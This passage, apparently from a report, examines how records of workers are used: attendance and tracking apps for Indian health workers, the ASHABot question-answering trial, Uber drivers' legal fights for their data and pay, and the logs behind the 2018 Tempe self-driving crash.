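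The state feared that doctors would leave for private practice, so it allowed them more exempt days than nurses. Everyone used the same thumbprint reader, but it had the least effect on doctors, who were the hardest to replace. The government later dropped the scheme because doctors' attendance had not improved, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a summary by the research network that Dhaliwal directs. According to the same summary, overall attendance did not rise, which contradicts the published paper.

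Another experiment suggests that attendance data does more good when the system collecting it also helps workers do their jobs. Researchers randomly assigned biometric devices to tuberculosis treatment centres in urban slums across four Indian states. The devices logged when health workers arrived and whether patients took their doses, and prompted workers to follow up with patients who had missed one. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* reports that patients at centres with the devices were 25% less likely to interrupt their treatment and that staff there forged less data.

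### Shield 360 in Haryana

In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, officials in several Indian states told ASHAs to survey households through an app. Many could not afford a smartphone and asked the government for one. Haryana handed out phones to its 22,000 ASHAs in May 2021.

The health department then called the ASHAs to meetings at their local health centres. Coda Story, a news site, reports that about half the workforce left with an app called Shield 360 on their new phones. The app tracked the women's movements in real time, monitored their use of other apps and the internet, and let officials add or delete apps and information remotely. Sarbjeet, an ASHA and union official in Kaithal district, said that nobody had explained what the app could do. A friend of hers noticed that the phone's location kept switching itself on. "It felt like giving the remote control of our phone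 in their hands," Sarbjeet said.

Surekha, the union's general secretary, asked local IT specialists about the app, and they told her it was for surveillance. She told NewsClick, in *ASHA Workers in Haryana Reject Govt. Tracking App over Surveillance Fears*, that the coordinators who could open the women's phones were mostly men, that some ASHAs had already faced harassment, and that someone could plant material on a phone and use it for blackmail. The coordinators also kept the passcodes to themselves.

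Officials did not deny the remote access. The state coordinator of the National Health Mission, which runs the ASHA programme, said the phones were for official use and that the app would track the women's work, prevent misuse and help fix technical faults. A sales director at Advantal Technologies, which made the app, gave a similar reason. Employers commonly install software to manage phones they own, and Haryana owned these. But owning a phone is a better reason for monitoring its use than for tracking the woman who carries it, and her managers had not told her about either kind of monitoring.

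When the women objected, managers said that anyone without the app would have to return her phone, which would have left her unable to work. They also asked for the names of those who refused. The union responded by offering to return the phones. On 25 June, over 15,000 ASHAs held sit-ins across the state's 22 districts. In Kaithal, about 500 walked to the chief medical officer's office, sat down and held up their phones.

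Managers stopped insisting on the app and paused new installations. Most of the women in one group that Coda Story photographed had deleted it. After Sarbjeet uninstalled it, her district coordinator told her that the department's computers still showed the app on her phone as "active". The system may have failed to update an old entry, or something may have remained on the phone. She had no way to find out, because only the department held the record.

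### Location, photographs and pay

Haryana later introduced a different app for its health staff, as The Tribune reports in *Haryana health employees oppose geo-fencing attendance app over privacy concerns*. It uses facial recognition to mark attendance, works only near the assigned workplace, and raises an alert if someone moves more than 500 metres away during duty hours. The state made it compulsory for doctors, nurses, technicians and field workers. Staff objected that they already clocked in with a biometric system. Officials admitted that most staff had not downloaded the new app, but the department had not dropped the requirement.

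ASHAs in the southern state of Telangana also protested against GPS tracking. Their union leader complained of being monitored "as if we are not to be trusted", according to Deccan Chronicle's *ASHA workers protest GPS tracking, low wages*. The workers were expected to carry out 200 to 300 health screenings a day. New Lines Magazine dates the protests to 2025 and reports that the tracking remained in place.

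In January 2025, the municipal commissioner of Chhatrapati Sambhajinagar, a city in Maharashtra, ordered staff, including ASHAs, to use an app called Hajeri ("attendance"). According to BehanBox's *Why A Photo-Backed Attendance App Is Distressing Maharashtra's ASHA Workers*, they had to upload a photograph at about 9 am, 2 pm and 5 pm each day, and the app could read their location.

Before that, ASHAs went home when they finished their visits. Vaishali Borade, who supports a sick husband and a disabled daughter, used to cook for two households in the evening for 2,500 rupees each, then sell snacks in a park. After the change, she could no longer reach those jobs in time, and she now nurses an elderly man from 8 pm to 7 am, then goes home to get ready for her day as an ASHA. Other ASHAs described sitting in the health centre until five with nothing left to do, or being told to clean it.

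The commissioner told BehanBox that staff used to falsify the paper registers and that he was entitled to know where people on his payroll were. "What is the harm in knowing?" he asked. Falsified registers are a real problem, as the Udaipur nurses showed. But the harm to Borade came from the hours the app enforced, regardless of who looked at the data. The city calls her a volunteer, and a colleague's app listed the colleague's leave entitlement as zero.

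The union wrote five letters. In March the commissioner told its leaders that ASHAs need to mark only four hours a day, but he did not put this in writing, and medical officers kept them until five. The women didn't know who could see their photographs. The commissioner said the company behind the app had no access under its contract, but the workers could not check that. India's new data-protection law exempts much of what governments do.

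In 2021 the national government told Anganwadi workers to install Poshan Tracker, an app that follows the delivery of food to young children and mothers, and threatened to cut the pay of those who refused, according to Coda Story. An Anganwadi worker in Tamil Nadu told reporters for BehanBox's *From Caregivers to Data Workers* (2025), "Our attendance is the opening of the app." A worker whose phone battery died could therefore be recorded as absent while she was feeding children. Masoodi (2025, *Women in Healthcare*) interviewed ASHAs in Kashmir, where the state often cuts off the internet, and argues that digital attendance makes the women highly visible to the state but hides the work they do.

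### Visit verification in American home care

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 similarly requires states to electronically verify home visits funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each record must contain the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the visit's start and end times. States that do not comply lose some federal money.

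The law aims to prevent billing fraud. It does not require GPS tracking, though many systems use it. In *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Alexandra Mateescu found that aides did unpaid work to correct faulty entries and waited for late pay. The software also affected the people they cared for, since an outing to a shop or a friend's house could look like an irregular visit.

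The federal deadlines passed in 2020 for personal care, or 2021 for most states, and in 2023 for home health care. Some states refuse to pay for a visit without a matching record. In those states, an aide whose app failed has to prove that she was there. The required fields do not record how well she did the job.

### ASHABot and the nurses who answer for it

In all these cases the software recorded whether someone turned up or finished a task. An AI system that answers questions records what the worker does not know, which is more private. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives over 107 days in 2024. Microsoft's researchers built it with Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit.

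An ASHA sends a typed or spoken question on WhatsApp. The software searches a library of government guidelines and training manuals, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing, the bot replies that it has no answer and passes the question to the nurses. Once at least three nurses have sent relevant replies, the bot combines these into the most common answer and sends it to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team then approve any additions to the library.

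The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. They valued being able to ask questions that a nurse or doctor might scold them for. One had given two babies each other's vaccines in a crowded, chaotic session. She asked the bot about it, and she stopped worrying when it replied that the babies could have the missed doses the next month. The exchange gave her useful medical advice, but it also left a written record of her admitting the error under her phone number.

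The researchers did not show these conversations to the ASHAs' supervisors, but some women still held back. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it, thinking that the man who had introduced the bot was answering. Another would not ask about domestic violence because "It's in the records" and a leak could harm the family. Ramjee and colleagues call it a mistake to think that the questions were being monitored, but they also report that the research team and Khushi Baby's staff actively monitored the questions and answers for safety throughout. The women were therefore right that people were reading their questions, although nobody was grading them.

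The nurses had become overseers, but they corrected the bot only when it replied "I don't know." In a pilot with 374 questions, the bot gave that reply 75 times and gave 9 inaccurate answers. Under the design used in the field, nurses would have received the 75 unanswered questions but none of the inaccurate answers. The ASHAs were left to catch wrong answers, and they mostly trusted the bot.

| Stage of a question the bot could not answer | Number |
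|---|---|
| Questions passed to the nurses | 264 |
| Prompts sent asking a nurse to answer | 6,915 |
| Prompts a nurse accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages the nurses sent in reply | 788 |
| Questions that ended in an agreed answer | 19 |

An agreed answer took more than two days on average, by which time the ASHA had usually asked someone else.

The interviews give several reasons why the nurses ignored 78% of the prompts, which a manager who had only these figures might put down to laziness. The nurses were busy and unpaid for the extra work. Some questions left out whether the patient was a mother or a baby, and others were garbled, as when the software turned the BCG vaccine into "BCC". Many nurses also feared having their answers recorded. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, and most chose to ignore a question rather than reply that they didn't know. That was safer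 for them, but if several nurses had replied "I don't know", the people running the system could have seen where the official guidance had a gap.

The nurses got little feedback. The bot thanked them in the same words whatever they wrote, even if it was wrong. They asked to see the correct answer, or at least what the other nurses had said, which is roughly what the Mali workers got from their charts. Microsoft says its team is exploring the use of several AI models in parallel to check quality at scale. That could spare the nurses some work, but it would not settle who answers the questions that none of the models can.

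### How the cases compare

| Case | Who saw the data first | What it was tied to | What say the workers had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali dashboard | Supervisors and clerks, then the worker in a private meeting | Coaching | Two of them tested the design, and the rest consented to the trial |
| Udaipur time stamps | The charity, then health officials | Pay cuts and suspension | None recorded, though nurses lobbied officials against it |
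| Karnataka fingerprints | A central state office | Leave deductions, rarely made | None recorded |
| Shield 360 | Managers | Keeping the phone, and so the job | None until they protested |
| Hajeri | The city, and possibly the app's maker | Hours at the health centre | A spoken promise that local managers ignored |
| Visit verification | Care agencies, states and their contractors | Payment for the visit | Varies by state |
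| ASHABot | Researchers and Khushi Baby | Nothing | They chose to join |

Seeing the data first mattered less than one might expect. In Mali, the supervisors had every form before the worker saw her chart, but she was better off because the person reading the chart with her had watched her work and could do something about a medicine shortage.

The consequences tied to a record are a better guide to how people behaved. Where workers could lose money or a job over a bad entry, they broke machines, refused apps or made false entries, and sympathetic officials excused them. Penalties did work for a time in Udaipur, where attendance doubled, but they need officials who are willing to keep applying them. The comparison is imperfect, since the Mali workers also had a regular salary and a supervisor with time for them, while Borade had gone months without her ASHA pay when the app arrived. None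 of these studies used the same kind of record to coach one group and penalize another, which would separate the effect of penalties from that of poor conditions.

ASHABot's place in the table could change even if the software stayed the same. Ramjee and colleagues warn that the government might want to use such a bot to monitor what ASHAs know and to decide their incentives. If that happened, the log would already contain the question about the two babies and the vaccines.

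## Platform workers and their attempts to get their data back

An ASHA who wanted to know what Shield 360 had stored about her could only ask the officials who ran it. Ride-hailing drivers in Europe can legally demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart let anyone make such a data access request. Campaigners have helped hundreds of drivers make these requests, and drivers have used the law to challenge suspensions and check their pay.

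Platform workers can have difficulty getting the data they request. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver from the outskirts of Lille, says he drove 60 to 70 hours some weeks for less than €6 an hour. He couldn't understand why other drivers earned more, so he asked Uber for all the data it held about him. He says Uber refused or only partly met each request. In 2019 he helped organise protests, and Uber cut off his account without an explanation. Ben Ali suspected that software had made the decision and complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL.

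### What the platforms record

A ride-hailing app records a driver's location, the jobs it offers him, the ones he accepts, his waiting times, his routes and his passenger ratings. Delivery apps keep similar records on couriers, such as the customer rating that caused the Australian rider to lose his account.

The platform uses these records to decide who gets a job. Worker Info Exchange International, a campaign group that is suing Uber, says Uber used to match drivers with passengers mainly by location and arrival time but now relies on increasingly complex software (Richardson 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

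The records also affect pay. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, describes how Uber once paid British drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that it was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

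Uber has also suspended drivers when its systems classified them as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Drivers could lose their accounts because of low ratings too.

Drivers have to guess at most of this. One told the Oxford researchers that when the offers stop, he wonders whether the system has stopped sending them because he just rejected two, and thinks he had better accept the next one whether it suits him or not. He may be wrong about how the software works, but he changes his behaviour anyway.

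### Three cases in Amsterdam

A group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had just won a British Supreme Court case about Uber drivers' employment rights, led the action. It had support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data.

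The first judgments came in March 2021. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the Ola ruling was the first he knew of in which a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. People subject to such a decision can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The court did not apply Article 22 to Uber's suspensions, because it accepted that people had reviewed them.

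The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on 4 April 2023. The drivers had asked for different things in each case:

- Private hire drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with jobs in batches, set prices in advance and worked out their average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, one of a set of case summaries.
- Drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud wanted the data behind the decision, WageIndicator reports in its summary of the second case.
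- Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. They also wanted some of their data in a form they could take elsewhere, according to WageIndicator. (The EU's later Platform Work Directive contains a portability right of its own.)

The legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information. According to the ADCU, Uber had to tell the deactivated drivers which factors it had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". Ola had to disclose its scores and profiles. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports this part of the outcome, but despite its title, the rulings concerned data, not employment status.

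The drivers did not get the explanation as soon as they won. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

### Whether the reviewers counted

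Article 22 applies only to decisions made by software alone. If an employee has properly examined a flagged account and decided to close it, the driver cannot use Article 22 to demand an explanation. The drivers' rights therefore depended on what Uber's reviewers had done.

Uber said that its software had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today. The drivers received a notice saying that Uber had found fraud and closed their accounts, but nobody from Uber had spoken to them. The appeal court ruled that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated, as Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports. That report describes the practice of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, but Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions,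 records the same finding.

The two courts applied the same article to the same suspensions, but the first believed that the reviewers were overseeing the software and the second did not. This changed what Uber had to tell the drivers. Human oversight counted in law only if Uber could prove it from the facts, and a company policy promising a review was not enough.

Good oversight records could have helped Uber here, especially by showing how often reviewers cleared drivers the software had flagged as suspicious and let them keep working. The drivers could not easily get this evidence themselves, because a data access request returns data about the person who makes it, and much of a reviewer's log is about the reviewer.

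The reviewers also had an interest in the outcome, although they were not parties to the case. The word "symbolic" describes how Uber used them and does not prove that any of them was lazy. They may have had strict instructions or very little time, as the Cigna doctors did.

### The fine of August 2026

Ben Ali's complaint extended beyond his own account. He met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who runs PersonalData.IO, a Geneva group that helps platform workers get their data. A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 drivers to the CNIL. The CNIL worked on them with the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

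On 17 August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for events between 2018 and 2022. The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The regulator found that software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and had blocked drivers with low ratings both temporarily and permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention", whereas the 2023 court had found some human review, which it criticised.

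Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account for fraud without a human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The files on those 126 drivers should be enough to establish whether a person reviewed each case, since any review would have left a record of the reviewer's login and the time.

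Uber has now stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The drivers filed their collective complaint in 2020, so even a successful complaint took six years to lead to a penalty. The drivers will not receive the money, and Dehaye's group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

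### What 258 drivers' files revealed about pay

A driver can learn from his own file why he was suspended, but not whether Uber has cut everyone's pay or he has just had a bad month. Binns and colleagues therefore combined the files of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver had signed an affidavit that let Worker Info Exchange request and receive their data. Two researchers spent time in the organisation's office over two years, and 15 drivers at a workshop helped choose what to measure.

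One of the drivers' concerns was the definition of working time. Uber counts the time a driver spends going to a pick-up or carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time he spends on the app waiting for a job. These are the average hourly earnings in the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel:

| Working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
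|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| The tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Most of the fall in hourly pay disappears under Uber's definition because drivers were waiting longer. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. Among the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered. This fits drivers' suspicion that they get less work if they refuse jobs, but the difference was small and could have other causes.

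Uber says its share of the fare has stayed stable, and the study partly supports this. The mean was still 25%, but the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. On others, it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber's average percentage cut can stay the same while its share of total fares rises. Suppose Uber keeps 5% of a £10 fare and 45% of a £40 fare. Its average cut is 25%, as before, but it has taken £18.50 out of £50, or 37%. In the real data, Uber also took a higher percentage of higher fares. The researchers calculate that what Uber kept per hour of a driver's work rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. These amounts are before Uber's other costs, so they aren't profit.

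The finding about predictability is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in another. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. They conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' old knowledge much less useful. But in the same table, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 for 2024. The −54 may reflect an unstable model, or a change in Uber's files, more than what drivers could expect to earn.

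The sample is also small next to the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and drivers who sign up for help with their data may have had more trouble than most. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as a growing number of drivers.

Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the figures, and that its British drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March. That total doesn't contradict the study, since it comes to about £770 a week for each of 100,000 drivers, or 40 hours' work at £19.06 an hour. Uber has better grounds for rejecting Worker Info Exchange's own estimate that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year. The estimate assumes that Uber's commission rose from 20% to 30%, which is a worldwide figure, but Uber took an average of 25% in the British files.

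### From an audit to a claim for damages

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in Britain and six EU countries. It claims to represent thousands of them, according to *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema*, an AFP report in La Nación. The group argues that dynamic pay and job allocation are automated decisions that breach Article 22. It also objects to Uber using drivers' data to develop AI, and wants compensation and an order to stop.

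The group commissioned the consultancy Oxera to use driver data to estimate the losses. Oxera found that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. The British figure includes a fall of £3.44 an hour in real terms, close to the £3.14 in the Oxford study. The similarity is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because a party to the case paid for Oxera's work and the two datasets may include some of the same drivers.

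The claimants' website, Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, lets drivers join the claim by filling in a form. This is much less work than analysing their own trips, and it moves the burden of proof from the individual driver to an organisation with lawyers and economists.

### Shipt and FairFare

American workers have no general right to their data like the GDPR's, so some have pooled data without asking the platform. The Shipt Calculator, which researchers developed with non-profit worker groups, collected screenshots from people who shopped and delivered for Shipt so that they could track and compare their pay. After Shipt introduced a new pay algorithm, the pooled data showed that pay had risen for some workers and fallen for others, much as Binns and colleagues later found at Uber. A worker could not have learned this from her own screenshots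 alone.

Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) reduced the work further in *FairFare* with a web tool that gathers drivers' past trips and payments. They built it with a drivers' union in Colorado that had failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could quote internal data.

The organisers first wanted to investigate misleading offers and bonuses. But an offer disappears after 15 to 30 seconds, so a driver would have to screenshot it in that time, perhaps while driving. They chose to measure the platform's share of each fare instead, since this requires only what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips.

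In 2024, Colorado passed the law, which requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced both the wording and the passage of the bill. The organisers worked on the tool and the campaign, so they are well informed but not neutral, and nobody can tell whether the bill would have passed without the data.

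The number of trips makes the evidence look stronger than it is. FairFare has roughly 1,700 trips per driver, which is plenty to describe those 45 drivers but much weaker evidence about all the drivers in Colorado. The union would probably have learned more from a hundred more drivers with a few weeks of data each than from another 76,000 trips by the same people. A workers' group in California used 12,000 rides by 55 drivers, a similar number of people, to estimate that drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. Calacci and colleagues credit that study with helping to prompt laws that protect drivers in other states.

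### What it takes to get and use the files

In December 2023 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €10 million, partly because it had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their data. The decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023) has a section on how hard drivers found it to reach the digital request form. The form was in Uber's app but was not easy to reach, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. Uber had also not told drivers in enough detail how long it kept their data, so they could not judge whether they might lose evidence by waiting.

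A driver who succeeds in getting their data receives a folder of 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them spreadsheets from different parts of Uber's systems. The trips are not numbered, so the Oxford researchers had to match each fare with a payment by comparing the times to find Uber's cut.

Uber's files also changed without warning. Until February 2022, a column called "original fare" held what the passenger had paid. After that it appeared to hold something else, and Uber's commission disappeared from the payments file. In February 2023 the column seemed to return to its old meaning. Uber may have had an ordinary reason, because it had changed its payment arrangements after the Supreme Court ruling. As a result, nobody can calculate from these files what Uber kept in the year just before dynamic pricing, and the researchers had to compare the new system with an older period.

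Files may also leave out what the platform has inferred about a person. A driver can reconstruct many of his trips from memory or bank statements, but not a fraud score. Ola's drivers had to go to court for theirs. Even a complete file does not stop the platform from using the data, which is one reason some economists are interested in data ownership.

Calacci and colleagues write that platforms' non-compliance hampered Worker Info Exchange's attempt to pool data through requests. The Oxford study has 258 sets of files, but Binns and colleagues also describe the effort as hard. They say it often took complaints to regulators and legal representation, and they advise other researchers to avoid mass requests unless a specialist organisation can share the work.

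Overseers would need similar help. A clinician could ask her employer for a record of every alert she answered, and might learn how often she overrode the tool. To find out whether the tool was wrong unusually often, she would also need her colleagues' records and someone to explain the data fields.

### Reasons for platforms to withhold data

Platforms have a serious argument that detailed explanations would help drivers commit fraud. If Uber told drivers exactly how long a detour must be to trigger an investigation, a dishonest driver could stay just below the limit, and passengers would pay more. Uber also argued in court that more detail would expose trade secrets. The Court of Appeal did not accept these arguments as grounds for refusing an explanation. It ordered Uber to disclose the weights at an aggregate level, which is a sensible compromise because a driver can learn that detours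 counted heavily against him without learning where the limit is.

Passenger safety can justify more secrecy. Suppose a passenger reports that a driver harassed her. If the platform gives him the full complaint with its date and time, he may be able to work out who she is and where he dropped her off. But he needs to know what he is accused of to respond. A human reviewer with access to the full complaint can help if she actually reads it and hears the driver's side.

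Ordinary trips raise a similar problem because a driver's record of a trip is also a record of the passenger's. Exact addresses and times can reveal where a passenger lives and when she visits a clinic. Ratings with timestamps could also let a driver work out who gave him one star.

Pooling the data adds risks for the drivers, since a leak could reveal their homes and habits. The Oxford files cover almost a decade of some drivers' working lives. The researchers removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code that they could not trace back to the driver, though the driver or Worker Info Exchange could. The first stage of processing took place in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a single laptop that only one senior staff member could use.

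Codes do not remove the risk entirely. Anyone who knows that a driver was at an airport at 4:10 one morning could look for the matching trip and then read the rest of his history. People in small groups are also easy to identify in published figures. About 4% of the 258 drivers, or roughly ten, were women, so a table of women's pay by age group could show what one of them earned.

Most of these risks come from exact places and times. To check Uber's cut, a driver needs the fare, his own payment, the length of the trip and a number that links them, but not the passenger's address. The files he receives today lack the linking number.

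## Records as evidence when an overseen system fails

When an AI system injures or kills someone, police, safety investigators and lawyers want the kind of records that Uber's drivers struggled to get. Safety investigators want to know why the accident happened so they can help prevent another. Prosecutors need to decide whether anyone committed a crime, and a civil jury may divide responsibility for the damage by percentage. They all need logs that usually belong to the company that built or ran the system. That company may also be the defendant, and the overseer may have only her memory as evidence.

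### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water was left. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.

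Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the phrase "human error" leaves out the people who designed the instruments, the managers who ignored a filter that kept clogging, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance.

Logs can narrow an investigation to the overseer's actions. A log may record her click to the second, under her name, but omit the decision to buy a confusing display or halve the staff, which was made in a meeting months earlier.

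The term is also easy to misuse, since anyone who gets blamed can claim to be a crumple zone. To judge the claim, an investigator has to work out what the person could have seen and done.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs and a camera facing the driver to reconstruct the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

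| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
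| 1.2 | Registered an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

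Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking on. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

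Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that controls the system, but its log recorded no input from her at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

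### What the video could not settle

The cabin camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, but the phone was out of its view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, Uber's messages contributed to the distraction.

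This is harder to believe because she had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and the work phone was on the passenger seat. A record of what was open on the work phone might have settled the question, but the streaming record can't, since a show can play without anyone watching it.

Video from the forward-facing camera could have wrongly cleared the safety driver. Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But investigators who went to the road at the same time of night could see much better there than in the video. In a police test with the same car, an officer saw a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. Polk (2019), a prosecutor who reviewed the case, also concluded that the video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis.

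Uber supplied most of this evidence. Investigators could check its data on the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo's own recording modules, and the two matched. They had no second source for how the software had classified Herzberg.

### How little Uber had used its cameras

Uber could have noticed the problem earlier. Its policy banned phones at the wheel, and cameras in the cars could show whether operators obeyed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found that 18 operators had broken the rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often they checked.

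The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode, and nobody had reprimanded her. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so she had no colleague with her who could tell her to look up.

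People tend to watch an automated system less closely if it rarely fails, which researchers call automation complacency. A company that expects this can use video of its operators to coach them before anyone is hurt. Uber rarely used its recordings this way, and after the crash they became evidence against the operator. They also counted against Uber, because the NTSB listed its ineffective oversight of operators among the causes.

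When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car again. It also installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The new system monitors operators much more closely than the old one, but it can also warn them in time to prevent a crash.

### How Vasquez and Uber fared in law

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These findings do not decide who is liable. American law also bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This rule is one of several schemes that separate safety investigation from punishment.

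Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county, had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before. In a March 2019 letter, she wrote that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but she did not explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

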